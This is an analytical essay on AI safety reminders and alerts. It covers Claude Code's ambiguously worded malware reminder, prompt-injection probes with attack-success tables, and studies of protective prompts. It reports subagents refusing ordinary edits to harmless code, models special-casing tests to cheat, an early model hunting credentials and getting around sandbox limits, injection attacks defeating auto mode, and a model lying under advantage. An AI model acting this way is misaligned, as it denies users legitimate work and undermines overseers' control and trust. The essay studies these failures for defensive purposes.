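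## When the malware reminder stopped legitimate work

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that the malware reminder no longer made two of its models safer. That same month, users were complaining that the reminder made Claude Code refuse ordinary work. Agents opened harmless files and then declined to edit them, sometimes after recognising that they were harmless. The most likely cause is that the reminder's wording lacked an "if".

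### The missing condition

The reminder had four sentences. The first told the model to consider whether each file it read was malware. The second said that the model could and should analyse malware and explain what the malware was doing. The third was "But you MUST refuse to improve or augment the code." The fourth said that the model could still analyse existing code, write reports and answer questions about the code's behaviour.

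Whoever wrote the reminder almost certainly meant "the code" to refer to the malware in the previous sentence, so that the model may explain malware but not improve it. But the sentence doesn't say "if it is malware", so "the code" can also mean whatever file the model has just read, malware or not. The last sentence makes this second reading more plausible because its list of permitted work leaves out editing.

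Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a field to a data structure in a harmless program. An agent that reads the reminder as conditional opens the file, finds no sign of malware and adds the field. An agent that reads it as unconditional also finds no sign of malware but refuses anyway, perhaps offering a report instead. If the file is malware, the agent refuses on either reading, so a test that used only malicious files would not reveal the ambiguity.

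Anthropic's newer models completed most of the permitted work in tests that included the reminder. So they can't often have read the reminder as unconditional, unless few of those tasks involved editing an existing file.

### Two bug reports and a forum post

Issue #47027 on Claude Code's public GitHub page described refusals caused by the reminder, and its closing note said that version 2.1.92 had fixed them. A blog post about the refusals, Rentier Digital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, dates the closure to February. That is probably a mistake, because Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists version 2.1.92 as released on April 4.

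The new report, issue #49363, came from a user running version 2.1.111, which Anthropic released on April 16. The program file still contained the reminder's text. If the fix ever worked, it stopped working within nineteen version numbers.

It is unclear what the fix changed. None of the release notes from 2.1.91 to 2.1.114 mention the reminder. Pico (2026), in *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code*, writes that the fix was meant to make the wording less ambiguous, and Rentier Digital thinks it did not change the wording, but neither gives evidence.

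Another possibility, which fits the dates better, is that the fix for #47027 switched the reminder off only for particular models, so a new model would have received it until someone added that model to the list. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on the same day as version 2.1.111, and the user's subagents were running on that model. Anthropic's April system card also describes using the reminder only with models whose security it improved. This is a guess, but it would explain how an old bug could return without anyone changing the text.

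In late April, a user posted about the problem on the forum Hacker News under the title *Regression*. The user had been generating code with Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic supplies the harness, and complained of paying for sessions that ended in refusal. The user believed Anthropic had dealt with the earlier bug only because of a Hacker News discussion, and hoped another would have the same effect.

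Anthropic investigated complaints about Claude Code that month. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, it traced worse responses to three separate changes and said it had resolved them all by April 20, in version 2.1.116. Those fixes did not settle this issue, which Pico found still open on April 29.

Anthropic seems to have removed the reminder by the summer. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026) lists the prompts that a script extracts from each release, and its list for version 2.1.186, dated June 22, has no entry for the malware reminder where alphabetical order would put it. Anthropic may have renamed or moved the reminder, but removal is the simpler explanation.

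### Five subagents on one project

The user who filed #49363 was refactoring a legitimate open-source project written in Rust, with five subagents running in parallel. Three refused to write code, and the other two finished their work. According to Rentier Digital, all five had the same model, harness and prompt, and differed only in which files they had to read first.

When the parent agent asked one subagent why it had stopped, the subagent answered, "Harness-level system reminders take precedence over user instructions in my operational rules." One subagent produced a detailed implementation plan instead of code. The unconditional reading of the reminder allows this, since a plan is a kind of report and doesn't change the file.

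The subagent's answer suggests how ranking instructions turned its misreading of the reminder into a refusal. A request to edit a file would normally help clarify an ambiguous rule, because a ban on editing any file would make a coding agent useless. The subagent seems to have treated the request only as a lower-ranking instruction that the reminder overrode, rather than as evidence of what the reminder meant.

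### Why agents took the reminder literally

One explanation is that a subagent starts with a fresh context, without information about what the user is trying to do. Pico reports that the main agent interpreted the reminder sensibly but the subagents didn't. Context also seemed to help a participant in the Hacker News discussion, who told Claude that the code wasn't malware, after which Claude agreed and stopped scanning those files.

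But missing context can't explain the Managed Agents failures. In those sessions, the agent had already concluded that the file was not malware when it decided it could not write code, so it would have learned nothing new from more information about the user's purpose. Missing context also doesn't easily explain why two subagents finished while three refused, since all five had equally fresh contexts.

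Repetition may also have contributed. The harness added the reminder to every file read and, according to Pico, to the results of text searches too. If an agent has a 5% chance of taking each copy literally, and each copy is an independent chance to go wrong, the probability of a refusal after n copies is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

That gives 5% after one copy, 23% after five and 64% after twenty. Rentier Digital says that refusals typically came around the third or fourth file read, but gives no counts. The copies also probably don't act independently, since an agent that has interpreted the reminder sensibly once, and then edited a file, has a precedent in its context for doing so again. Nobody appears to have tested the effect by varying the number of copies.

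Rentier Digital mostly blames the new model. According to Anthropic's release notes, Opus 4.7 followed instructions more literally, especially at lower effort settings, and would not silently generalise an instruction from one item to another. On this account, earlier models had been supplying the missing condition themselves. The timing fits this explanation, and so does another bug report, #53207, in which a model described the reminder as two separate rules: check whether the file is malware, and do not modify any code.

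Still, literal reading can't fully explain the behaviour. Issue #47027 almost certainly came before Opus 4.7, and another user noticed similar behaviour in Opus 4.6. The release notes partly support this explanation but also count against it, because a model that doesn't extend an instruction from one item to another should be less likely to extend a rule about malware to a harmless file. The models' own explanations match what the agents did here, but they aren't reliable evidence of what caused it. Rentier Digital acknowledges that Anthropic has not confirmed the diagnosis.

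The reminder's ambiguous wording is the best-supported explanation, because it accounts for agents that judged a file correctly and refused anyway. The other explanations are possible reasons why only some agents misread the reminder. Researchers could distinguish between most of them by running the same editing tasks with and without the words "if it is malware", on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, as main agent and as subagent.

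Pico argues that better wording won't solve the problem for long, because the next safety instruction will be ambiguous in its own way. Pico proposes giving each subagent a signed token identifying who started it and its task, so that the harness can skip the warning for trusted users. The post promotes a company that is building such tokens. The tokens might help when the right response depends on who is asking, but an identified user with a good record can still ask for malware. An agent that has found a file harmless also doesn't need proof of identity to edit it.

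### What the reminder cost

The most detailed cost estimate comes from an older bug report, #17601. According to Rentier Digital's account of it, a developer intercepted Claude Code's traffic and counted 10,040 reminders over 32 days, none of them attached to malware. The reminders wasted an estimated 5.3 million tokens a month, or $133 at the prices Anthropic charged developers for Opus 4.

That is roughly 530 tokens per reminder, but the four sentences total fewer than 100. The estimate must therefore include something else, such as reprocessing the same text with each request or the model's reasoning about it. The estimate also comes from a single user, and caching would reduce the price of repeated text.

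The reminder was meant for people writing malware, but this developer received more than 300 a day and had no use for any of them. None of the 10,040 reminders led to malware being found. That doesn't prove the reminder was useless, because an honest developer has little malware to find.

A refusal costs the customer more than the warning does. In the Managed Agents sessions, the customer paid for the file reads, the malware analysis and the agent's decision to stop, and got no code. Nobody has published a total for such sessions. Splitting work among subagents makes the problem worse, because one refusal can leave the whole job unfinished. If each of five subagents independently refused 10% of the time, 41% of jobs would have at least one refusal.

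A commenter, cfcf14, wrote that their employer, a financial services company, had temporarily blocked Opus 4.7 in its code editor, partly because the model used so many tokens considering whether ordinary tasks involved malware. cfcf14 didn't say that the editor used Claude Code's harness, so the suspicion may have come from the model's training rather than the reminder.

Other complaints from that month had different causes. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers were seeing an error message saying that Anthropic had blocked their request under its usage policy. In issue #50162, a user authorised to look for security flaws said that work which ran on April 15 failed on April 17, after Anthropic had applied new cybersecurity safeguards to Opus 4.6 as well as Opus 4.7. An outside filter produces an error when it blocks a request, whereas an agent that misreads the reminder writes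 a polite explanation and often cites a system instruction. Rentier Digital counts hundreds of refusal reports, but both kinds of complaint were circulating at the time, so the count may include both.

User reports therefore don't give a refusal rate. The five subagents in #49363 were not a random sample, because the user filed the report after seeing them fail. People whose agents edited their files as usual had nothing to report, and nobody counted them. Even in a random sample, three refusals out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

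### Relying on the model's judgement

In this episode, the model had to use its trained judgement to work out what the author of a faulty reminder meant, so that the reminder didn't block legitimate work. Trained refusals and reminders are usually discussed as protection against harmful work, with one as the backstop for the other.

Models often used their judgement to correct for the faulty sentence in the reminder. This apparently worked for the two subagents that finished, the main agent that had started them, and most of the developers who received the reminder for months before the April complaints. But because the models made the correction silently, the fault stayed hidden and Anthropic had little reason to fix it.

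In the Managed Agents sessions, the agent recognised that the file was harmless but didn't use that judgement to interpret the rule, so the reminder still stopped legitimate work. Training a model to follow instructions precisely, and to put the operator's instructions above the user's, can make it less likely to use its judgement in this way, even if the training improves the model in other ways. A company that changes the model in its harness therefore needs to retest its existing reminders on ordinary work, even if their wording hasn't changed.

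The malware reminder didn't explicitly allow the model to use its judgement, unlike the long-conversation reminder in Anthropic's chat apps, which Claude may disregard when it isn't relevant. But such a blanket permission would have been risky for a malware rule.

### Whether the reminder was worth keeping

One participant in the Hacker News discussion called the reminder an insurance policy for Anthropic, paid for by its users. Others suspected that Anthropic was in no hurry to fix a bug that made customers buy more tokens. Some participants pointed out that this suspicion doesn't easily fit fixed-price subscriptions, under which Anthropic bears the cost of wasted tokens.

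The argument for such a reminder is that it helps agents refuse disguised requests, because a user can hide the purpose of the work but has to show the agent the code. Refusals of these requests rose sharply in Anthropic's 2025 tests, though an expanded system prompt also contributed.

The reminder was also easier to remove in Claude Code than in Managed Agents. Participants in the discussion suggested deleting the text from Claude Code's program file or filtering it out of the traffic, and Piebald offers a tool that edits the program's built-in prompts. A determined malware author could do the same. Managed Agents customers can't change the harness, which made the reminder harder to evade but also left customers with legitimate work no way around it.

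Where the reminder does make a model safer, Anthropic could keep it and address most of the complaints by changing its wording and frequency. Rentier Digital suggests putting the condition first: if the file appears to be malware, refuse to improve it, and otherwise proceed normally. Unlike a general permission to ignore the reminder, this wording is as strict about malware as the original. It is untested, and Rentier Digital concedes that it has no clean solution for rules that depend on what the user intends.

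A participant in the Hacker News discussion proposed changing the harness instead. The model would check the file in a separate copy of the conversation. If it found no malware, the harness would discard the check and resume from the point before it. The customer would still pay for the analysis, but the agent would start its edit without an instruction that it could misread.

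## Warnings added when a detector flags a tool result

Claude Code's malware reminder followed every file read, and the developer who counted 10,040 copies found none attached to malware. For prompt injection, Anthropic instead uses a classifier to inspect each tool result and warns the model only if the result seems to contain a planted instruction.

This design suits prompt injection better than malware. A detector can often recognise a planted instruction from the tool result alone, because the text tries to direct the agent, whereas judging whether the agent should improve a suspicious program would require working out what the whole program does and why the user wants it.

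### How an alert works

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox, and one email contains text telling the agent to forward private messages to a stranger.

1. The agent calls its email tool, and the harness receives the messages.
2. The detector checks them before the model acts on them.
3. If the text looks like an instruction planted for an agent, the harness adds an alert to the context. Otherwise, the model sees only the messages.
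4. The model chooses its next action. Ideally, it writes the summary, forwards nothing and tells the user about the suspicious email.

The detector can miss the planted text, leaving only the model's training as protection. Even when the detector flags the text, the model can disregard the alert, perhaps because it mistakes the alert for part of the attack.

As before, a and b are the failure rates without and with the added text, here the shares of attacks that succeed. Of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, let m be the share that the detector misses, and let g be the share of flagged attacks that the model obeys anyway. Then

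b/a = m + (1 − m)g

If the detector misses 5 of 100 attacks, all 5 succeed, and the model obeys 10% of the 95 it was warned about, then 14.5 attacks succeed in total. A better detector can prevent at most 5 of these. The other 9.5 depend on how the model responds to warnings.

The best evidence on g comes from Wang and colleagues, who added a one-line warning to runs already known to contain an attack, so missed detections could not affect the result. The warning failed to rescue about half of the runs or more, depending on the model. The models tested were small and open, and larger ones may follow warnings more reliably.

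### The older defence of repeating the request

In an earlier defence that needed no detector, the harness repeated the user's original request after each tool result, so that the last instruction the model read came from the user and not from a web page or email.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested this in 2024 in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. The defense reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o, but more than a quarter of attacks still succeeded. They also tried a detector that stopped the agent whenever it flagged a tool result. Stopping the agent prevented more attacks, but false alarms made it fail many harmless tasks.

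Repeating the request reminds the model what the user wants but doesn't warn it that anything is wrong. This is little help when the request is open-ended, because an instruction planted in an email can look like part of the job if the user asked the agent to do whatever the emails require. Anthropic's 2026 system cards instead report on training against prompt injection, detectors that check tool results, and a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

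### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports attack success with and without added safeguards. For coding and computer use (operating a computer through its screen), Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks based on what has worked. The table shows how often Shade's first attempt succeeded and the share of attack goals for which at least one of 200 attempts did. All the models ran without extended thinking, a mode that gives them more time to reason.

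| Task and model | One attempt, without safeguards | One attempt, with safeguards | 200 attempts, without safeguards | 200 attempts, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Sonnet 4.5 | 31.6% | 1.7% | 87.5% | 25.0% |
| Coding, Opus 4.5 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Coding, Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, Sonnet 4.5 | 19.0% | 12.8% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Computer use, Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 18.8% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
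| Computer use, Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 85.7% | 64.3% |

In coding, the safeguards cut the success rate of first attempts against Sonnet 4.5 by 95%. Opus 4.6 resisted every coding attack even without them. In computer use, they halved the success rate of first attempts against Opus 4.6, but an attacker with 200 attempts still achieved nearly two thirds of its goals.

These figures are an upper bound on the alerts' effect, because other safeguards, such as blocking, may have stopped some of the attacks. Anthropic writes only that its safeguards "primarily" take the form of classifiers that alert the model.

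Even if alerts were the only safeguard, the results would not always show whether the detector or the model had failed. For Sonnet 4.5 in coding, b/a is about 0.05, so the detector could not have missed much more than 5% of attacks, and the model could not have disregarded much more than 5% of alerts. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, b/a is 0.5, which could mean that the detector missed half of the attacks, or that it caught them all and the model disregarded half of the alerts. The first problem calls for a better detector and the second for different wording or training. Anthropic could distinguish between them by reporting how many of the successful attacks had triggered an alert.

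The results for 200 attempts also show that some goals are much easier to attack than others. If every attempt against the protected Sonnet 4.5 had an independent 1.7% chance of success, the attacker would reach about 97% of its goals within 200 attempts, but it reached only 25%. The safeguards therefore failed fairly often on a minority of goals and held in all 200 attempts on the rest.

Anthropic tested browser agents in 389 scenarios, giving its own attacker ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, at least one attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.5 in 49.36% of scenarios. With the newest safeguards, that fell to 2.06%. For Opus 4.6, it fell from 2.83% to 0.77%, or from 11 scenarios to three. Most of the newer model's resistance came from training, but the safeguards still seemed to help.

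### Fewer false alarms, slightly more misses

The browser tests also compared two versions of the safeguards, and the older version stopped slightly more attacks. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in six scenarios with the old version and eight with the new one. For Opus 4.5 the count rose from four to six, and for Opus 4.6 from one to three. These differences are small enough to be chance, but all three models did worse with the new version. But the new version raised 15 times fewer false alarms in real traffic.

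Anthropic's choice makes sense because attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of a million tool results contain an attack, and that a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless results. The detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms and nine or ten genuine ones. Cutting false alarms by a factor of 15 would still leave about 670, so only about 1.4% of alerts would be genuine.

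A model that abandons its task at every alert would then be wrong almost every time, much like the subagents that refused to edit harmless Rust code. An alert works better as a reason to reread the tool result. Harmless results often contain instructions, such as the installation steps in a project's guide or a colleague's email asking for a report. The model can compare the flagged text with the user's request, which the detector may not have access to.

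Anthropic reports how much the false alarm rate fell, but not the rate itself. Its injection tables cover only attacks and don't show how many ordinary tasks the agent completed with the safeguards on.

### A stronger attacker

Training had not solved the problem, despite Opus 4.6's perfect coding score. By September 2026, Gray Swan had trained a stronger version of Shade, which succeeded against later Claude models in nearly every scenario. Anthropic published the results in its card for Claude Fable 5.1, where it calls the detectors "prompt injection probes". Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and all the models in the table used extended thinking.

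| Model | Successful attempts, without probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, without probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 | 35 |

For Fable 5.1, the probes prevented 77% of the successful attempts but protected only two more scenarios completely. An attacker who can keep trying can eventually succeed even if each attempt has only a small chance. Real attackers usually have fewer chances, because each extra attempt makes discovery more likely. An outside attacker also doesn't know the target's setup, whereas Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it was tested on.

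The probes prevented 80% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5. One possible reason is that the attacks that beat Sonnet 5 were the least obvious ones. If training had already taught Sonnet 5 to resist text that plainly looks like a planted instruction, the remaining attacks would also be the hardest for a detector to spot. Alternatively, Sonnet 5 may be less responsive to alerts, as the later Sonnet 5.5 may be to genuine system messages.

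When a model was already hard to attack, the probes made no measurable difference. In the computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 both with and without probes. Against Sonnet 5 without extended thinking, the older version of Shade succeeded in 0.15% of its coding attempts without probes and 0.20% with them. The difference is about four attempts out of 8,000, too few to suggest that the probes did harm.

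### When another safeguard changes the model

Fable 5.1's coding results mostly reflect the behavior of Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that can answer requests the cybersecurity classifier blocks. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through it. None of the 2,826 requests Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

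A safeguard against misuse seems to have made the agent easier to hijack by passing its work to a less robust model. However, the comparison is not entirely fair to Opus 4.8, because the classifier determined which requests that model received, and the attacks in them may have been stronger. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still hands cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. It should do so less often than Fable 5.1, because Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.2 resists planted instructions as well as Fable 5.1 did when it answered directly, fewer handovers should mean fewer successful attacks.

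### Alerts combined with blocking

Claude Code's auto mode adds a second classifier alongside the probes that check incoming tool results. This classifier checks the agent's tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Users previously had to approve such calls themselves.

In the September browser test, 29 of 1,100 attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode. Anthropic did not report results for the probes alone in this test, so we can't attribute the lack of successful attacks to the alerts. The attacks were developed against the older Opus 4.7, with no chance to adapt them to auto mode. Even with no failures in 110 scenarios, the true failure rate on similar scenarios could be nearly 3%.

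*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test, commissioned by Anthropic, in which an outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and no attack succeeded. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then built an attack designed for auto mode that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. The attack never told the model to do anything harmful, so a detector looking for planted instructions would have had little to flag.

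Rehberger's attack got past both layers of auto mode, although the layers act at different points and Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. This is one reason not to multiply the two failure rates. Another is that the errors of Yang's AI checkers overlapped.

Blocking can also prevent a model from responding to an attack it has recognised. Willison reports that in a few of Rehberger's runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but auto mode denied the command. A warning would have left Claude free to clean up, but it would also have let a deceived model continue, so the better choice depends on how often the model recognises the attack.

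### Other developers

Google described a related defense for Gemini in June 2025. Classifiers filter out content that appears to contain malicious instructions, and the system surrounds the remaining content with text reminding Gemini to do the user's task and ignore other commands. The reminder's wording is fixed, so it can't include a warning that a particular email looks suspicious.

OpenAI puts less weight on detecting every attack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved. OpenAI's March 2026 guidance, as summarised by the security company Penligent, is to design agents so that a successful attack can do only limited damage. The inbox agent, for example, could need the user's approval before sending any message outside the company. This step would still protect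 the messages if the detector missed the planted text or the model ignored the alert.

No one has published a comparison of these companies' alerts. Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks compares their models, but it tests Claude without its injection probes. After 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer. Most of the other models were between 24% and 53%. Claude's lead therefore does not come from alerts, and other companies' models probably have the most to gain from a good alert.

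## Tests of safety reminders in other models and tasks

Researchers have also tested short safety reminders on hospital decisions, office agents, requests for help with crime, and coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The reminders usually reduced harm, but in tests that reported failure rates with and without one, the reduction in failures ranged from about a sixth to about 70%.

Safety reminders go back at least to 2023, when Xie and colleagues proposed the "self-reminder" as a defence against jailbreaks. They placed the user's message between two short instructions telling ChatGPT to be responsible and not to produce harmful content. The jailbreak success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3%. ChatGPT only had to write an answer in these tests, so a written refusal was enough.

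A similar reminder did much less for models controlling a simulated hospital robot. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions, in nine categories based on the American Medical Association's ethical principles. On average, the models violated the principles 54.4% of the time. The reminder reduced violations only modestly in 17 of the least safe models, which had few working refusals for it to strengthen. These models may also be bad at following instructions in general, including the reminder.

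### A general warning to agents

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (June 2026) is a much larger test on agents, with 12 models, 1,072 scenarios and simulated tools. The agent has an office job, such as reviewing old files or processing building permits. Another model plays the user and presses the agent for up to four turns to do something it shouldn't. Each agent goes through every scenario twice, with different standing text each time. One version says that the agent is "trusted to operate independently" within its normal work. The other says that actions outside normal operations are "strictly prohibited" and that the agent must pay attention to the risks of its actions.

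Across both versions, one with a warning and one with trusting text, the agents behaved unsafely in 47.1% of runs. Most models behaved more safely with the warning. The improvement was clearest when the danger was that the agent would exceed its authority, pursue the wrong goal or misunderstand what the user wanted.

The warning made little difference for most models in the "robustness" scenarios, which involve misleading information, gradual persuasion or a long series of steps. Average unsafe rates there were between 64.7% and 77.9%, so the agents had plenty of room to improve. The warning also did little for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but they had little room to improve because they behaved unsafely in fewer than 10% of runs.

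One of the robustness scenarios, in which an agent has to update a building permit, suggests why a general warning can fail. According to a summary, the building passed every inspection, but the original records show that it still needs a second fire inspection. In one run, the agent opened the records, reported that it had found no discrepancy, and closed the permit when the user pressed it to. Updating permits is part of that agent's normal work, so a ban on actions "outside normal operations" gave it no clear reason to stop, whereas a rule against closing a permit while the records disagree would have given it one. Similarly, in *REDAgentBench*, a reminder of the specific rule prevented far more violations than a general prompt to be careful.

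The researchers also looked for the main cause of failure in 170 unsafe runs. Poor reasoning about authority was the most common (48 runs), followed by giving in to pressure (40) and misreading the context (29). A warning about prohibited actions is most relevant to the first cause. An agent that has misread the context may believe its action is permitted, and the warning doesn't correct that belief.

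Some of the gap may still be due to the trusting prompt. The test also probably understates how often agents fail under sustained pressure, since the unsafe rate rose from 43.3% to 49.4% when the researchers raised the limit from four turns to ten in 180 scenarios. Human labels matched the main AI judge's 78.1% of the time, close to the 80.0% agreement between two people labelling the same run.

Safer models in this test also tended to complete more of their legitimate work. This comparison is between models and combines the results from both prompts, so it doesn't show whether the warning made any given agent refuse work it should have done.

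### Hospital decisions

*Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reminder stops models from following unsafe orders in a hospital. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York led the work, and *Communications Medicine* published the final version in September 2026. The study used 501 variants of 50 invented situations and 100 cases based on real discharge recommendations, for a total of 601 cases. In each case, someone asks the model to do something unsafe, such as operating without formal consent or skipping a follow-up blood test to reduce workload. The model then picks one of four actions, two harmful and two safe.

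Each case appeared in a neutral version and under six kinds of pressure, including a direct order from a senior doctor and a senior doctor's promise to take the blame. Testing 20 models with several wordings and ten runs per combination produced more than 10 million answers.

The reminder cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. Market Business News reports that 19 of the 20 models improved. The rate fell from 10.6% to 7.2% in the invented cases and from 46.6% to 24.5% in the discharge cases. The discharge cases made up a sixth of the set but accounted for more than half of the overall reduction.

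Omar and colleagues suggest that models failed more often on the discharge cases because real medical text is ambiguous, which makes an unsafe order look legitimate. That may be part of the reason, but the researchers wrote the unsafe requests in both sets, so differences between the requests may also matter. In all the published discharge examples, the request is to leave something out, such as a referral, a scan or a laxative. Skipping a referral looks less alarming than operating without consent, and a model could easily treat it as an ordinary scheduling decision.

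#### The three wordings

The reminder came in three wordings, which Omar, in *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, the study's supplement, describes:

- The policy wording told the model to stop, verify or escalate if an option conflicted with hospital policy, the law or documentation standards.
- The risk wording told it to choose the option that most reduced the immediate risk to the patient and left a documented plan.
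- The verification wording told it to check identity, consent, compatibility and monitoring, and to escalate if it couldn't.

The risk wording comes closest to stating the answer, since the model only has to compare the options. With the policy wording, the model first has to identify a conflict. The verification wording suits a case about missing consent better than one about a cancelled scan. The risk wording should therefore do best on the discharge cases, but the published results combine all three wordings. The wordings could probably still be compared, because there are exactly three times as many answers with a reminder as without, which suggests that the researchers ran the whole set with each wording.

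#### Pressure and escalation

Pressure had a much smaller effect than the reminder. By Omar's counts, models without a reminder made a harmful choice in 16.1% of neutral cases and 17.6% of cases with an order from a superior. With the reminder, the figures were 9.2% and 10.6%. In the discharge cases without a reminder, the rate was slightly higher in the neutral version (48.6%) than in the version with a superior's order (48.0%), although the paper describes the neutral rate as the lowest. Most of the harmful choices therefore seem to come from the unsafe request itself, which is present in every version.

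The reminder may also have the drawback of making models escalate more often. Of the two safe options, the first was usually to do the job properly and the second was usually to escalate the matter to someone else. In the invented cases, the reminder reduced harmful choices by 3.4 percentage points but raised choices of the second safe option by 12.9 points, from 26.8% to 39.7%. Nearly three quarters of that increase was matched by a fall in choices of the first. In one case, a model asked to skip the required steps after an urgent brain scan can follow the steps, or follow them and escalate as well. Both answers are safe, but escalating takes up a colleague's time.

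A model that escalates more when it receives an unsafe order may be behaving well, but it would be a problem if it also escalated ordinary orders. The study can't show how often that would happen because all its cases contain an unsafe request.

#### From multiple choice to action

These were multiple-choice answers, which probably made the reminder look more effective than it would be in an agent. The options always included two safe actions, and some of the reminders used the same words as the options, such as "escalate". An agent would have to come up with a safe action itself, find a tool for it and risk leaving the original task unfinished. It could also choose the safe action in its written response and then make the harmful tool call, as models did in *Mind the GAP*.

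The overall reduction is less certain than the range Omar and colleagues give, 6.4 to 6.5 percentage points, because all 10 million answers come from just 50 invented situations and 100 discharge cases. According to Market Business News, 80.4% of the groups of ten repeated runs gave the same type of answer every time, so most repeats added little information. The result differed between the invented and discharge cases, so a different set of cases could easily give a different figure.

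It is also unclear which models the results describe. The 20 models in the March preprint include proprietary ones, but Market Business News describes the published study as a test of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The published paper calls the work a proof of concept and doesn't estimate the risk in real hospitals.

A year earlier, Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reported that a built-in reminder cut chatbots' errors nearly in half when prompts contained false medical information. Those errors were easier to reduce with a reminder, because a chatbot can heed a warning about false information and still answer the question.

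### A refusal policy in the system prompt

xAI, the company behind the Grok models, uses protective text as one of its main safeguards. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), it describes a refusal policy that it places in the system prompt, in addition to safety training. The policy tells the model to decline requests that show a clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm, for example through violent crime, fraud or hacking. A further instruction warns the model about jailbreaks.

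With these safeguards, Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful chat requests, and no more than 1% even with a jailbreak added. It refused less reliably as an agent, answering 14% of requests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks that require tools. Prompt injections succeeded 2% of the time in AgentDojo. The gap between the chat and agent results would be expected if refusals weaken when a model acts, but the tests used different requests, so tools may not be the only reason for it.

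xAI writes that the policy "greatly reduces" harmful answers, but it doesn't publish the rates without it. The effect could be anything from a large rescue of a weakly trained model to a small improvement on a good one. xAI also says that Grok 4 reasons about the policy before answering, which makes its refusals more precise. This is plausible, since a written rule gives the model a boundary to apply, but the card has no figures for harmless requests that would confirm it.

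The same system prompt also tells Grok 4 to be honest, with a weaker result. In a test that puts the model in situations where lying is advantageous, it contradicted its own beliefs 43% of the time. xAI says the instruction reduced this rate, but again doesn't give the rate without it.

These results date from August 2025. Protective text worked less well in Cartagena and Teixeira's test of the newer Grok 4.1 Fast, where their safety prompt removed only about a third of the model's forbidden tool calls. But they wrote that prompt themselves, so the result doesn't show how well xAI's policy works.

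### Instructions not to cheat

Anthropic has tested a different kind of protective instruction, one against cheating on coding tasks. It measured how often its models cheated with and without the instruction when a task had no honest solution. For example, a user might ask for a program that passes a set of tests, two of which contradict each other. The model can report the contradiction, or it can cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns whatever each one expects.

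*Claude Code*, an unofficial summary of parts of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that telling models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The cheating rate fell from 37.5% to 20.0% for Mythos Preview, from 40.0% to 27.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 45.0% to 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition. If that was the sample size, Mythos Preview cheated seven fewer times with the instruction and Opus 4.6 three fewer times, and the difference between the two models could be chance. The evidence that cheating remained a problem is stronger, because all three models still cheated at least eight times in 40 with the instruction.

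The summary also reports similar behavior outside these tests, where early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes searched for credentials and got around the limits of their sandbox after Claude Code explicitly warned them not to.

### What explains the spread

The table compares the tests that reported failure rates with and without protective text.

| Test | Failures without the text | Failures with it | Share removed |
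|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks of ChatGPT, 2023 | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| Hospital decisions, discharge cases | 46.6% | 24.5% | 47% |
| Hospital decisions, invented cases | 10.6% | 7.2% | 32% |
| Impossible coding tasks, Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 47% |
| Impossible coding tasks, Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% | 31% |
| Impossible coding tasks, Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 17% |

Differences between models clearly explain some of the variation. In *Mind the GAP*, six models received the same safety wording for the same tasks, and the wording removed between a fifth and three quarters of their forbidden calls, depending on the model.

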